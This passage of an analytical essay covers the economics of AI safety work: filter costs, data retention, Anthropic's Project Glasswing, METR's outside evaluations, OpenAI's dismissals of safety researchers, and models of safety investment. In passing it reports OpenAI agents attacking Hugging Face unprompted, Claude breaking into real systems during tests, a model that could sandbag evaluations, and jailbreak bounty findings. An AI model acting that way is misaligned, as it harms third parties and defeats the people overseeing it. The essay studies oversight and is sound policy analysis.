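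So research can greatly reduce the cost of a safeguard, and a company that plans to run the safeguard anyway has a strong financial reason to pay for that research. A company that runs no filter saves nothing by making filters cheaper, but it may start running one once someone else has published a cheap version. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, counts making safeguards cheap enough for others to adopt among the main ways a leading company can reduce risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that a company can pay a very small "safety tax" for a large benefit, and that competitors are more likely to copy measures that cost them little. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, but the filter illustrates his point well.

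The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent of requests to 0.05 percent. But the old filters in the table refused only 0.073 percent, so the drop from them is about a third, and the two systems in between refused even fewer requests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old filters' rate, they would have found three or four. That is encouraging, but a difference of two or three could be chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, though experts working outside the reward programme found some for the version before it.

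### Refusing the wrong people

A filter also costs money when it blocks a harmless request, because the customer may go elsewhere. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, it blocks one request in 2,000, and some of those should be blocked. Most customers would never notice, but the 2025 filter's false alarms were more noticeable in conversations about chemistry, so a chemist might find the product unreliable.

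Filters that cover more subjects interrupt more people. Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter is triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent. Customers are better off with a weaker model's answer than with a refusal, but they still don't get an answer from the model they paid for.

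Anthropic said it had made these filters cautious so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they would catch some harmless requests. With more time, it could presumably have made them more precise. It chose to inconvenience some customers rather than delay the release for everyone, and promised to reduce the false alarms later.

### Customers who want no records kept

Monitoring requires keeping records of customers' traffic, which some customers don't want their supplier to do. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle other people's confidential information, and many companies had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with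 Claude Fable 5* reported that the rule overrode the earlier zero-retention contracts.

Anthropic promised not to train models on these records. According to CMOtech UK, it wanted them so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over several requests, and reduce false alarms. The records also help against thieves who use the model with a company's stolen login details, because only someone who can see the traffic is likely to notice the account's strange behavior. These are good reasons to keep records, but most of the people protected are not the customers whose data Anthropic would keep. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raised the possibility of governments seeing such records.

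The rule seems to have hurt sales, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the quarter before, which was slow growth for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's data-retention issues among the likely causes of the slowdown and notes that Anthropic discusses them in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. He also mentions unpopular Opus models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and perhaps the summer season. If retention cost Anthropic 1 percent of that quarter's revenue, it lost about $168 million in three months. That is more than the new filter would cost in a year on the invented $10 billion bill, even though keeping records takes hardly any computing power.

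Anthropic gave way within three months. On September 1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records in cloud systems that the customer controls but still lets automated software search them for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) credits more than 100 customers and three large cloud companies with helping to develop the system. The system reached public beta in late November (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026).

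In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. The filters that act during a conversation presumably still worked, but Anthropic lost some of its ability to spot slower attacks. In June it had called the records necessary, and by September it was willing to do without some of them for a few months. The new system may well give both sides most of what they want. If it does, Anthropic will have reduced the burden of monitoring much as it did with filters, by paying engineers to find a better design.

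### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Last-mile safety work also includes making a model beneficial, which sometimes means choosing who gets it first. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Attackers could use it to break into computers, and defenders could use it to fix the flaws, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start.

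On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

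The $100 million is the price of the credits, which presumably cost Anthropic less to provide. It is only about 0.15 percent of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly taking in by September. Anthropic may have given up more in sales by keeping its best model from the general public for nine weeks. Judging from the third-quarter figures, its revenue over those weeks was around $8 billion, so a general release that raised revenue by 2 percent would have brought in another $160 million. Nobody knows the true figure, and some of the money would have been spent on running the model.

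By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. All Firefox users benefit, whether or not they have paid for Claude.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and classified 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

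Maintainers had by then repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and poor AI-written bug reports had already overloaded them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic reasonably explains that publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix one. But outsiders couldn't check most of the findings, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone unless someone repairs it.

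The slow repairs matter because defenders' head start doesn't last. AISI found that, by December, anyone could download an open model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Early access helps defenders only if they patch their software before attackers get a similar model, so a company that wants the public to benefit may have to pay for human repair work as well as for the model. The $4 million in donations went partly towards this work, but it was a small share of what Anthropic offered, and spending more on maintainers might have done more good than additional credits.

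### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April Anthropic said that it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to sell models of the same class once it had better safeguards. On May 22 it wrote in an update that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 on June 9. It provided Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

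Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. That speed is a little surprising. Perhaps the new filters were nearly ready in May, and Anthropic did test them: according to TechCentral.ie, more than 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5 in its reward programme turned up no universal jailbreak. But the commercial pressure to release must also have been strong, and Anthropic seems to have accepted cautious filters and the retention rule so that it could release early.

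Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40 percent of the Mythos Preview price. General release at this price brought the model's abilities to many more people, for medicine, science and ordinary programming as well as security. Withholding a model also harms the public, and better filters reduce that harm by letting a company release the useful parts of a model sooner.

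The restricted release gave Anthropic goodwill, months of experience with a dangerous model in the hands of relatively trustworthy users, and the attention of companies that buy security software. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) expect cyber-defence to become a major line of business for Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite a report that the Mythos announcement set off a scramble for such tools, and note the irony of buying protection from the companies that helped to create the problem. Because Project Glasswing was both a public service and advertising, it is weak evidence that Anthropic would pay as much for a measure that brought it no customers.

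The scans of open-source software come closer to such a measure. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. A patch has since fixed it. Anthropic benefits somewhat from such repairs, since much of its own infrastructure runs on open-source software. But most of the benefit probably goes to people who will never know that the flaw existed, and a company can't charge them for it.

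## Why the work needs the developer's cooperation

How much outsiders depend on the developer varies from task to task. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing requests to evade DNA screening. Only OpenAI could supply that version for testing or fix it. By contrast, anyone can repair an open-source library without asking an AI company.

Outsiders include universities, nonprofits, government institutes, security firms and customers. They may need things that the developer controls: the model's weights, its training data, large-scale computing power, usage logs, the product itself and the authority to delay a release.

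| Task | What it needs from the developer | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for alignment methods | Nothing, if an open model will do | Outsiders alone |
| Testing a model already on sale | An ordinary account | Outsiders alone |
| Filtering one customer's traffic | An ordinary account | Outsiders alone |
| Repairing software, screening DNA orders | Nothing | Outsiders alone |
| Testing a model before release | Early versions, some with safeguards off | Outsiders with access |
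| Tracing a fault back to training | Training data, saved versions of the model | Outsiders with access |
| Investigating an incident | Complete logs | Outsiders with access |
| Retraining a closed model | Weights, training data, large-scale computing power | The developer |
| Filtering and monitoring all traffic | Control of the product, usage logs | The developer |
| Delaying or withdrawing a model | Authority over releases | The developer |

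Outsiders can do much of their testing with an ordinary user account. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test METR built with Epoch AI in which an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can finish tasks that would take people weeks. Outsiders can measure this sort of ability without access to a model's weights or training data, though they usually have to wait until the model is on sale.

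Incidents are harder to investigate from outside. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, although nobody had asked them to. According to Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts and estimated that about 700 agents took part. They made some of their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data.

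Outside investigators can also help a developer find incidents in its own logs. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while collecting files for METR, Anthropic noticed transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it.

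A contractor could in principle retrain a closed model or filter and monitor its traffic, if the developer handed over the weights, data and logs and agreed to use the result. At the rate Leike guessed for InstructGPT, the contractor would also need $50 million to $200 million to align a model that cost $1 billion to develop.

Money can't buy outsiders the authority to delay a developer's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents. Outsiders can recommend such a delay, but they can't order one unless a law gives them the power.

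### The hold-up problem

A nonprofit might spend two years developing an alignment method and then ask a developer to use it. The developer can say no, ask for changes, or use the method once and drop it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It arises when one party has to invest first, the investment is worth much less outside the relationship, and no contract fully settles what the other party will do later. In a standard example, a parts maker buys machines suited to only one carmaker, which can then demand a lower price for the parts.

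Suppose an outside group would have to spend $6 million to develop a method for one company's models, and the company would then spend $2 million to install it and gain $10 million from it. The project is worth doing because it would yield a net gain of $2 million (10 − 6 − 2). But if the two sides negotiate after the group has spent its $6 million, they bargain over the $8 million gain from installing the method (10 − 2). If they split this equally, the group receives $4 million and loses $2 million overall, so a group that foresees this won't start the project.

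Competition between buyers would help the group. If a rival company would pay $5 million for the same method, the group could count on at least that much. It would bargain with the first company over the other $3 million, and an equal split would bring its total to $6.5 million, enough to cover its costs. Methods that work on many developers' models are therefore less exposed to hold-up than methods made for one company.

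The two sides could also agree on a price before the work starts, but this is difficult for alignment research because nobody knows in advance whether the method will work, how the developer will build its next model or how much engineering the method will then need. Any contract will leave some of this open. In the theory of ownership that the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published in 1986, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Here that would be the developer, because it owns the model.

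Nonprofits often give their methods away, so they may care little about the price. But they still need the developer to adopt the methods and maintain them from one model to the next. For example, some methods monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. These stop working if the developer's next model reasons in a form that people can't read, and the people who created the methods have no say in that decision.

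A developer may also turn down a free method because installing it would cost more than the company would gain from it. This would happen even with a perfect contract, so it is a different problem from hold-up.

It's hard to say how much hold-up matters in practice, since nobody counts the methods that people never tried to develop. Developers have some reason to treat partners fairly, because they will want outside help again. This incentive probably protects a well-known evaluator better than a small research group the public has never heard of.

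### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of October 20, 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from a single confidential document, Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right in its main conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

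Anthropic was more confident on that point. Its risk report calls it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that Anthropic doesn't know about. It gives four grounds for this:

- experience with earlier Claude models
- experiments with deliberately harmful training
- the way Anthropic trained these particular models
- an alignment assessment of the finished models

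Anthropic says that each ground, taken alone, makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together the grounds can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if Claude models had learned to behave well whenever they suspected a test, both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment would be less reassuring.

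METR's emphasis on limited abilities seems reasonable, because abilities are easier to test than motives. A model that can't carry out a complicated attack will fail whatever its motives are, though a capable model might pretend to be weak. However, a more capable successor needs a new assessment, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The public version of the risk report left out some examples that METR's reviewers could read. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. METR's access allowed it to correct this impression, but not to publish the examples.

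### Evaluators inside the company

By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had begun to offer METR much more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within a developer with access close to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

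On October 15 Anthropic announced that the work had started. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should own no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it for money.

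METR published its first results from the deeper access on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that AI made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still can't check the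 estimate for themselves. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it matters a great deal who interprets it.

Cotra, who studies risks from AI, thinks this is a general problem with relying on evaluators. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An evaluator can therefore offer little more than an expert opinion based on secret evidence. She values outside evaluation but wants more of the evidence to be public, so other people can argue about it and develop standards.

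*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) is more critical. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it grants. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that houses some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

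The objection about authority is the strongest, and it is a form of the hold-up problem. METR has assigned staff to Anthropic and will spend months learning how the company works. This knowledge loses much of its value if Anthropic ends the arrangement, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisors. Anthropic did let METR publish two unwelcome findings, about misalignment in October and the early warning threshold in November. But neither finding stopped a release, as far as anyone outside knows, and one that did would be a much better test of METR's independence.

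Other companies have also given METR some access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted little that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October that the company was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. They wrote this while defending the dismissal of three employees who had worked on safety, at least two of whom had done so with outside organisations.

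### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on October 1, 2026 that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an internal investigation found the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders later said the investigation had uncovered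 a breach of trust beyond what the three described. They denied that the decision to dismiss them had anything to do with safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns.

The three gave their account in a letter to board members and safety leaders, which they later published. They wrote that, as far as they knew, they had dealt with outsiders only as part of their jobs. Korbak had worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work. Balesni had been seeking agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable, which required talking to other organisations. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove that access, later opened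 a sensitive message by accident, and reported this within minutes. All three also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. One of them wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its investigation and outsiders don't know exactly what information changed hands or what the rules were at the time. The two accounts could also both be partly true. Someone could break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to do safety work, and a company could punish a real violation more severely because the employee was a nuisance. OpenAI's promise to work with outside assessors is some evidence that the company doesn't object to such work in general, but it doesn't explain these dismissals.

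Whatever the truth, the case matters to outsiders who need access. Formal agreements rarely cover every question an investigator may ask, so employees must often decide what they can share. If they fear for their jobs, they will probably share less, even where the company would have allowed it. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Clear written rules would help both OpenAI and its staff tell a leak from ordinary cooperation.

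### Ways around the developer

Outsiders can reduce their dependence on developers in several ways, and open-weight models help most with research. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, read its internal states and test it with its safeguards off. Outsiders can now study Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only a few months behind the leading closed models in at least one dangerous skill, hacking. A company that offers an open model to its own customers can also do all the last-mile safety work for that service. But it can't make anyone else do the same, and a method that works on Kimi protects ChatGPT users only if OpenAI adopts it.

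Developers sometimes adopt each other's methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of them do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the story, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that are cheap and visible to job candidates or customers. It should work less well for practices that few outsiders would notice, such as monitoring a company's internal use of its models.

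Published tools can also make testing more independent. In May, Anthropic gave Petri, its toolkit for alignment audits, to a new nonprofit, Meridian Labs. In Petri, one model puts another through invented situations, and a third grades the transcripts for deception and other faults. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* also describes an add-on that tests a model with the real instructions and software that surround it in a product. Outsiders can run the basic tests with an ordinary account, but they may need the product's operator to cooperate on the more realistic ones.

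*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their private tests to independent organisations, which would run them on every company's models and publish only the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, as a precedent. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings help them sell cars. A similar scheme could work for AI models already on sale. However, a developer can update a model after the test, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

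Independent safety firms can protect individual customers. For example, a bank can pay one to filter everything its staff send to a model and everything they get back. But such a firm can't read the internal states of a closed model, so its filters need more computing power. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the best system without a probe to read those states used about eight times as much computing power as the one with a probe. The firm also filters only its own customers' use of the model, so it can't stop criminals, who won't hire it.

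Defences in wider society don't need a developer's consent. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and software maintainers can fix flaws, whichever model an attacker uses. These defences work best where an attacker has to get past something that outsiders control, such as a DNA supplier or a bank's login page. They help much less if a misaligned model sabotages research on the developer's own computers, where outsiders may not find out about it.

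## What a developer gains and loses by paying for safety

Only the developer can do much of the last-mile work, so it matters whether the developer gains by doing it. The simplest case is a company with no rivals.

When a company sells access to a model, the company and the customer both agree to the deal. An externality is a harm or benefit to anyone else. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed although it never bought anything. If the developer finds a flaw in free software and someone fixes it, millions of people benefit without paying. The social return on a safety measure is the private return plus these effects on others.

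A company that cares only about profit will fund a safety measure when its own expected savings, plus the profit from any extra sales, exceed the cost. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by two percentage points, and the company would bear half of the damage. The measure is worth $2 million to society as a whole (2 percent of $100 million) but only $1 million to the company. The company will buy it at $900,000 but refuse it at $1.5 million, although society would gain at either price.

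### A worked example

A developer would earn $200 million by releasing a model. The release would be worth $300 million to society, which includes the developer's profit. But the model could cause a disaster costing $10 billion, of which the developer would bear 30 percent, or $3 billion. (All these numbers are invented.)

At first the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. The developer's expected loss of $300 million is larger than its profit, so it doesn't release the model. Then researchers elsewhere publish an alignment method that cuts the chance to 5 percent at no cost to the developer. The developer could also pay $150 million for last-mile work, such as more testing and better monitoring, which would cut the chance to 1 percent. The table gives the expected results in millions of dollars.

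| What the developer releases | Chance of disaster | Result for the developer | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 10% | 200 − 300 = −100 | 300 − 1,000 = −700 |
| The model after alignment research | 5% | 200 − 150 = 50 | 300 − 500 = −200 |
| The model after research and last-mile work | 1% | 200 − 30 − 150 = 20 | 300 − 100 − 150 = 50 |

The developer picks the second row. Last-mile work would save it $120 million in expected losses (150 − 30) and cost $150 million. The same work would save society $400 million. The developer would still make a profit if it did the work, but it makes $30 million more by skipping it.

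Fairly small changes would reverse this decision. If engineers found a way to do the work for $110 million, the developer would pay for it out of self-interest. Anthropic's research on filters cut their computing cost by a much larger percentage than this would require. The developer would also pay if the work brought in more than $30 million of extra profit, for example from customers who wanted a safer model.

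### The dangerous valley

In this example, alignment research made society worse off. Before the research, the developer kept the dangerous model off the market out of self-interest. The research made the model safe enough that the developer chose to release it, even though it was still too dangerous for everyone else.

Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range of risk in which releasing a model benefits its developer but harms society on balance. In this example, the developer breaks even at a risk of 6.7 percent (200 ÷ 3,000) and society at 3 percent (300 ÷ 10,000), so the valley lies between 3 and 6.7 percent. Both gain from a release if the risk is below that range, and both lose if it is above.

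Economists call this behaviour risk compensation, and it is common outside AI. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Anthropic did something similar when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, improved its filters, and then sold Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. That doesn't mean Fable 5 was in the valley. Its release may well have been good for society, but nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate whether it was.

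A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. If the true risk in the example were 8 percent and the developer estimated 5 percent, it would release the model, lose $40 million on average and cost society $500 million. Guest and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous during training, so a developer faces much the same choice when it decides whether to start or continue a training run.

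The danger comes from stopping halfway, not from alignment research itself. If the research had cut the risk to 2 percent, society would have gained $100 million without any last-mile work. Last-mile work may also depend on the research, since monitoring and filters might not make a badly misaligned model safe at any price. Guest and colleagues want governments and foundations to support alignment work, and they expect that people can manage the problem.

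### Changing the developer's share

This result depends largely on the developer's 30 percent share of the damage. The next table varies that share and keeps everything else the same. It starts after the alignment research and again gives results in millions of dollars.

| Share of the damage | Release without last-mile work | Release with last-mile work | Developer's choice | Result for society |
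|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 40 | Release without the work | −200 |
| 30% | 50 | 20 | Release without the work | −200 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 | Do the work, then release | 50 |
| 60% | −100 | −10 | No release | 0 |
| 100% | −300 | −50 | No release | 0 |

The developer does the safety work only if it bears between 37.5 and 50 percent of the losses from a disaster. Below that range, preventing a disaster saves it too little to justify the work. Above it, even the safer model is a bad investment, so the developer doesn't release it and society loses the $50 million the release would have been worth.

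A developer that bears all of the damage makes the wrong choice because it would also pay the whole $150 million for last-mile work but receive only $200 million of the $300 million in benefits. Making companies bear more of the harm they cause will usually make them more careful, but it can keep useful models off the market if most of the benefits go to other people.

Guest and colleagues suspect that developers capture a larger share of AI's benefits than they bear of its risks, but did not try to measure either share. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a safety failure could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. All of these would probably cost more after a larger disaster, though not necessarily in proportion to the damage.

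A company also can't lose more than it has. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz, so it could pay $3 billion. After a $1 trillion disaster, its cash would cover at most 13 percent of the damage. Its shareholders could also lose the value of their shares, but once the company was bankrupt, further damage would cost them nothing. The developer's share of the damage therefore tends to shrink as the disaster grows. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warns investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

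A small company has even less to lose. If the developer in the example were worth only $1 billion, it would bear at most 10 percent of the damage. It would then release the original model, with its 10 percent risk, because it would expect to gain $100 million (200 − 100), even though the expected loss to society would be $700 million.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. Many managers would refuse a 5 percent chance of losing $3 billion for an average gain of $50 million, especially if they expected to lose their jobs after a disaster. This caution makes a large, established company safer than the table implies. It helps less when a company is short of money and needs a success to survive.

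### What a delay costs

Last-mile work can also cost a company sales by delaying a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a company's finance chief should work out the effects of a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch. The company may have already reserved computing capacity and promised customers a delivery date. During a delay, it keeps paying its bills while the new model earns nothing, and its financial forecasts and managers' pay can be affected.

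Anthropic's finances illustrate how much profit a developer might lose by delaying a model. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its adjusted operating margin at 11 percent, which implies a profit of about $1.85 billion. Suppose a new model would have raised that quarter's revenue by 5 percent, or $840 million. If Anthropic had already paid for the computing capacity, nearly all of this would have been profit, so a one-quarter delay would have reduced potential profit from about $2.69 billion to $1.85 billion, or by almost a third.

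Sharma argues that a company should set aside money for such delays in advance. That would keep the safety team from having to ask for a delay in the middle of a financial crisis, though the delay would cost just as much. Anthropic can probably afford to wait, but a company that needs the revenue to pay next month's computing bill may not be able to.

### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

The worked example treats the developer and its customers almost as one party. But many customers are companies that build products on a developer's model, and they can pay for safety too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out who would pay in a market with one model provider and several competing firms that use its model.

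Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but they bear the cost when it makes a mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the agencies and the chatbot's provider can reduce these mistakes by collecting more data for safety training.

The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
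2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Each company looks ahead and chooses what will earn it the most, given the earlier decisions. For each unit that a firm sells, its production and safety-related costs are

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

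Here n is the amount of safety data from the provider (plus one, to represent the model's original safety), and k is the amount the firm adds. The number a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the penalty for imperfect training. A higher β means additional data reduces mistakes faster. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the provider's general data suits the firm's task.

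For example, let ρ and β both be 0.5. If n is 10,000, the provider's data is worth as much to a travel agency as 100 examples of its own (the square root of 10,000), and the penalty is b ÷ 10. If the agency adds 300 examples, the total rises to the equivalent of 400 and the penalty falls to b ÷ 20. To halve the penalty without the agency's help, the provider would have to raise n to 160,000. But the provider's data would benefit every agency, while the 300 examples help only the agency that collected them.

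A firm keeps adding data until another example would cost more than it saves. This gives the firm a target for the total amount of data, and the provider's contribution counts towards it. If the provider contributes more, the firm adds less, but the total never falls.

### Why the firms may spend too much and the provider too little

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its competitors. The agency gains from all of this, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch agencies. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

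Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of the difference. If five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), each firm values a cost saving at 2.3 times what the saving adds to the industry's profit. With β at 0.5, each firm's target for safety data is then about 76 percent higher than the industry's ideal.

The industry's profit leaves out what customers gain from the products, so Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", which includes it. By that standard, the five firms' target is about 4 percent too low. It would be too high only if their products were more alike, above about 0.59 on the same scale. So competition can push safety spending closer to what is good for customers, even though the firms would earn more if they all agreed to spend less.

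The provider's safety training saves money for every firm, but the provider receives only part of the savings through its fees. Suppose it gets half of the gains in each negotiation and charges a subscription plus the cost of running the model. As long as the firms still add some of their own data, it will invest only about a quarter as much as would be best for the industry (0.5 squared, if ρ is 0.5). If it charges per token instead, it will invest about 18 percent as much.

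The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately after the provider has invested. This is much like the hold-up problem that outside researchers face. Still, the provider's return grows with the number of firms, since one round of training serves them all, and in a large market it may invest so much that the firms add nothing. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* invest too little.

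Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The formula describes frequent, fairly small errors that decline smoothly as training data increases, and the firms that use the model pay for them. A model that helps someone start an epidemic doesn't fit this description. Most of the victims would be neither customers nor suppliers of the travel agencies, so the parties negotiating fees would not take the victims' losses into account.

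The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, which rules out the performance taxes discussed earlier. It is purely theoretical, with no data on what real companies spend. I trust it most for everyday reliability, where its assumptions are plausible.

One result in the appendix resembles the dangerous valley. When Tsoy includes direct harm to consumers in the analysis, the ideal amount of safety training can fall. Safer models are cheaper for firms to use, so firms sell more, but some accidents happen however good the training is. If these accidents cause most of the harm, the extra use can add more harm than the training prevents.

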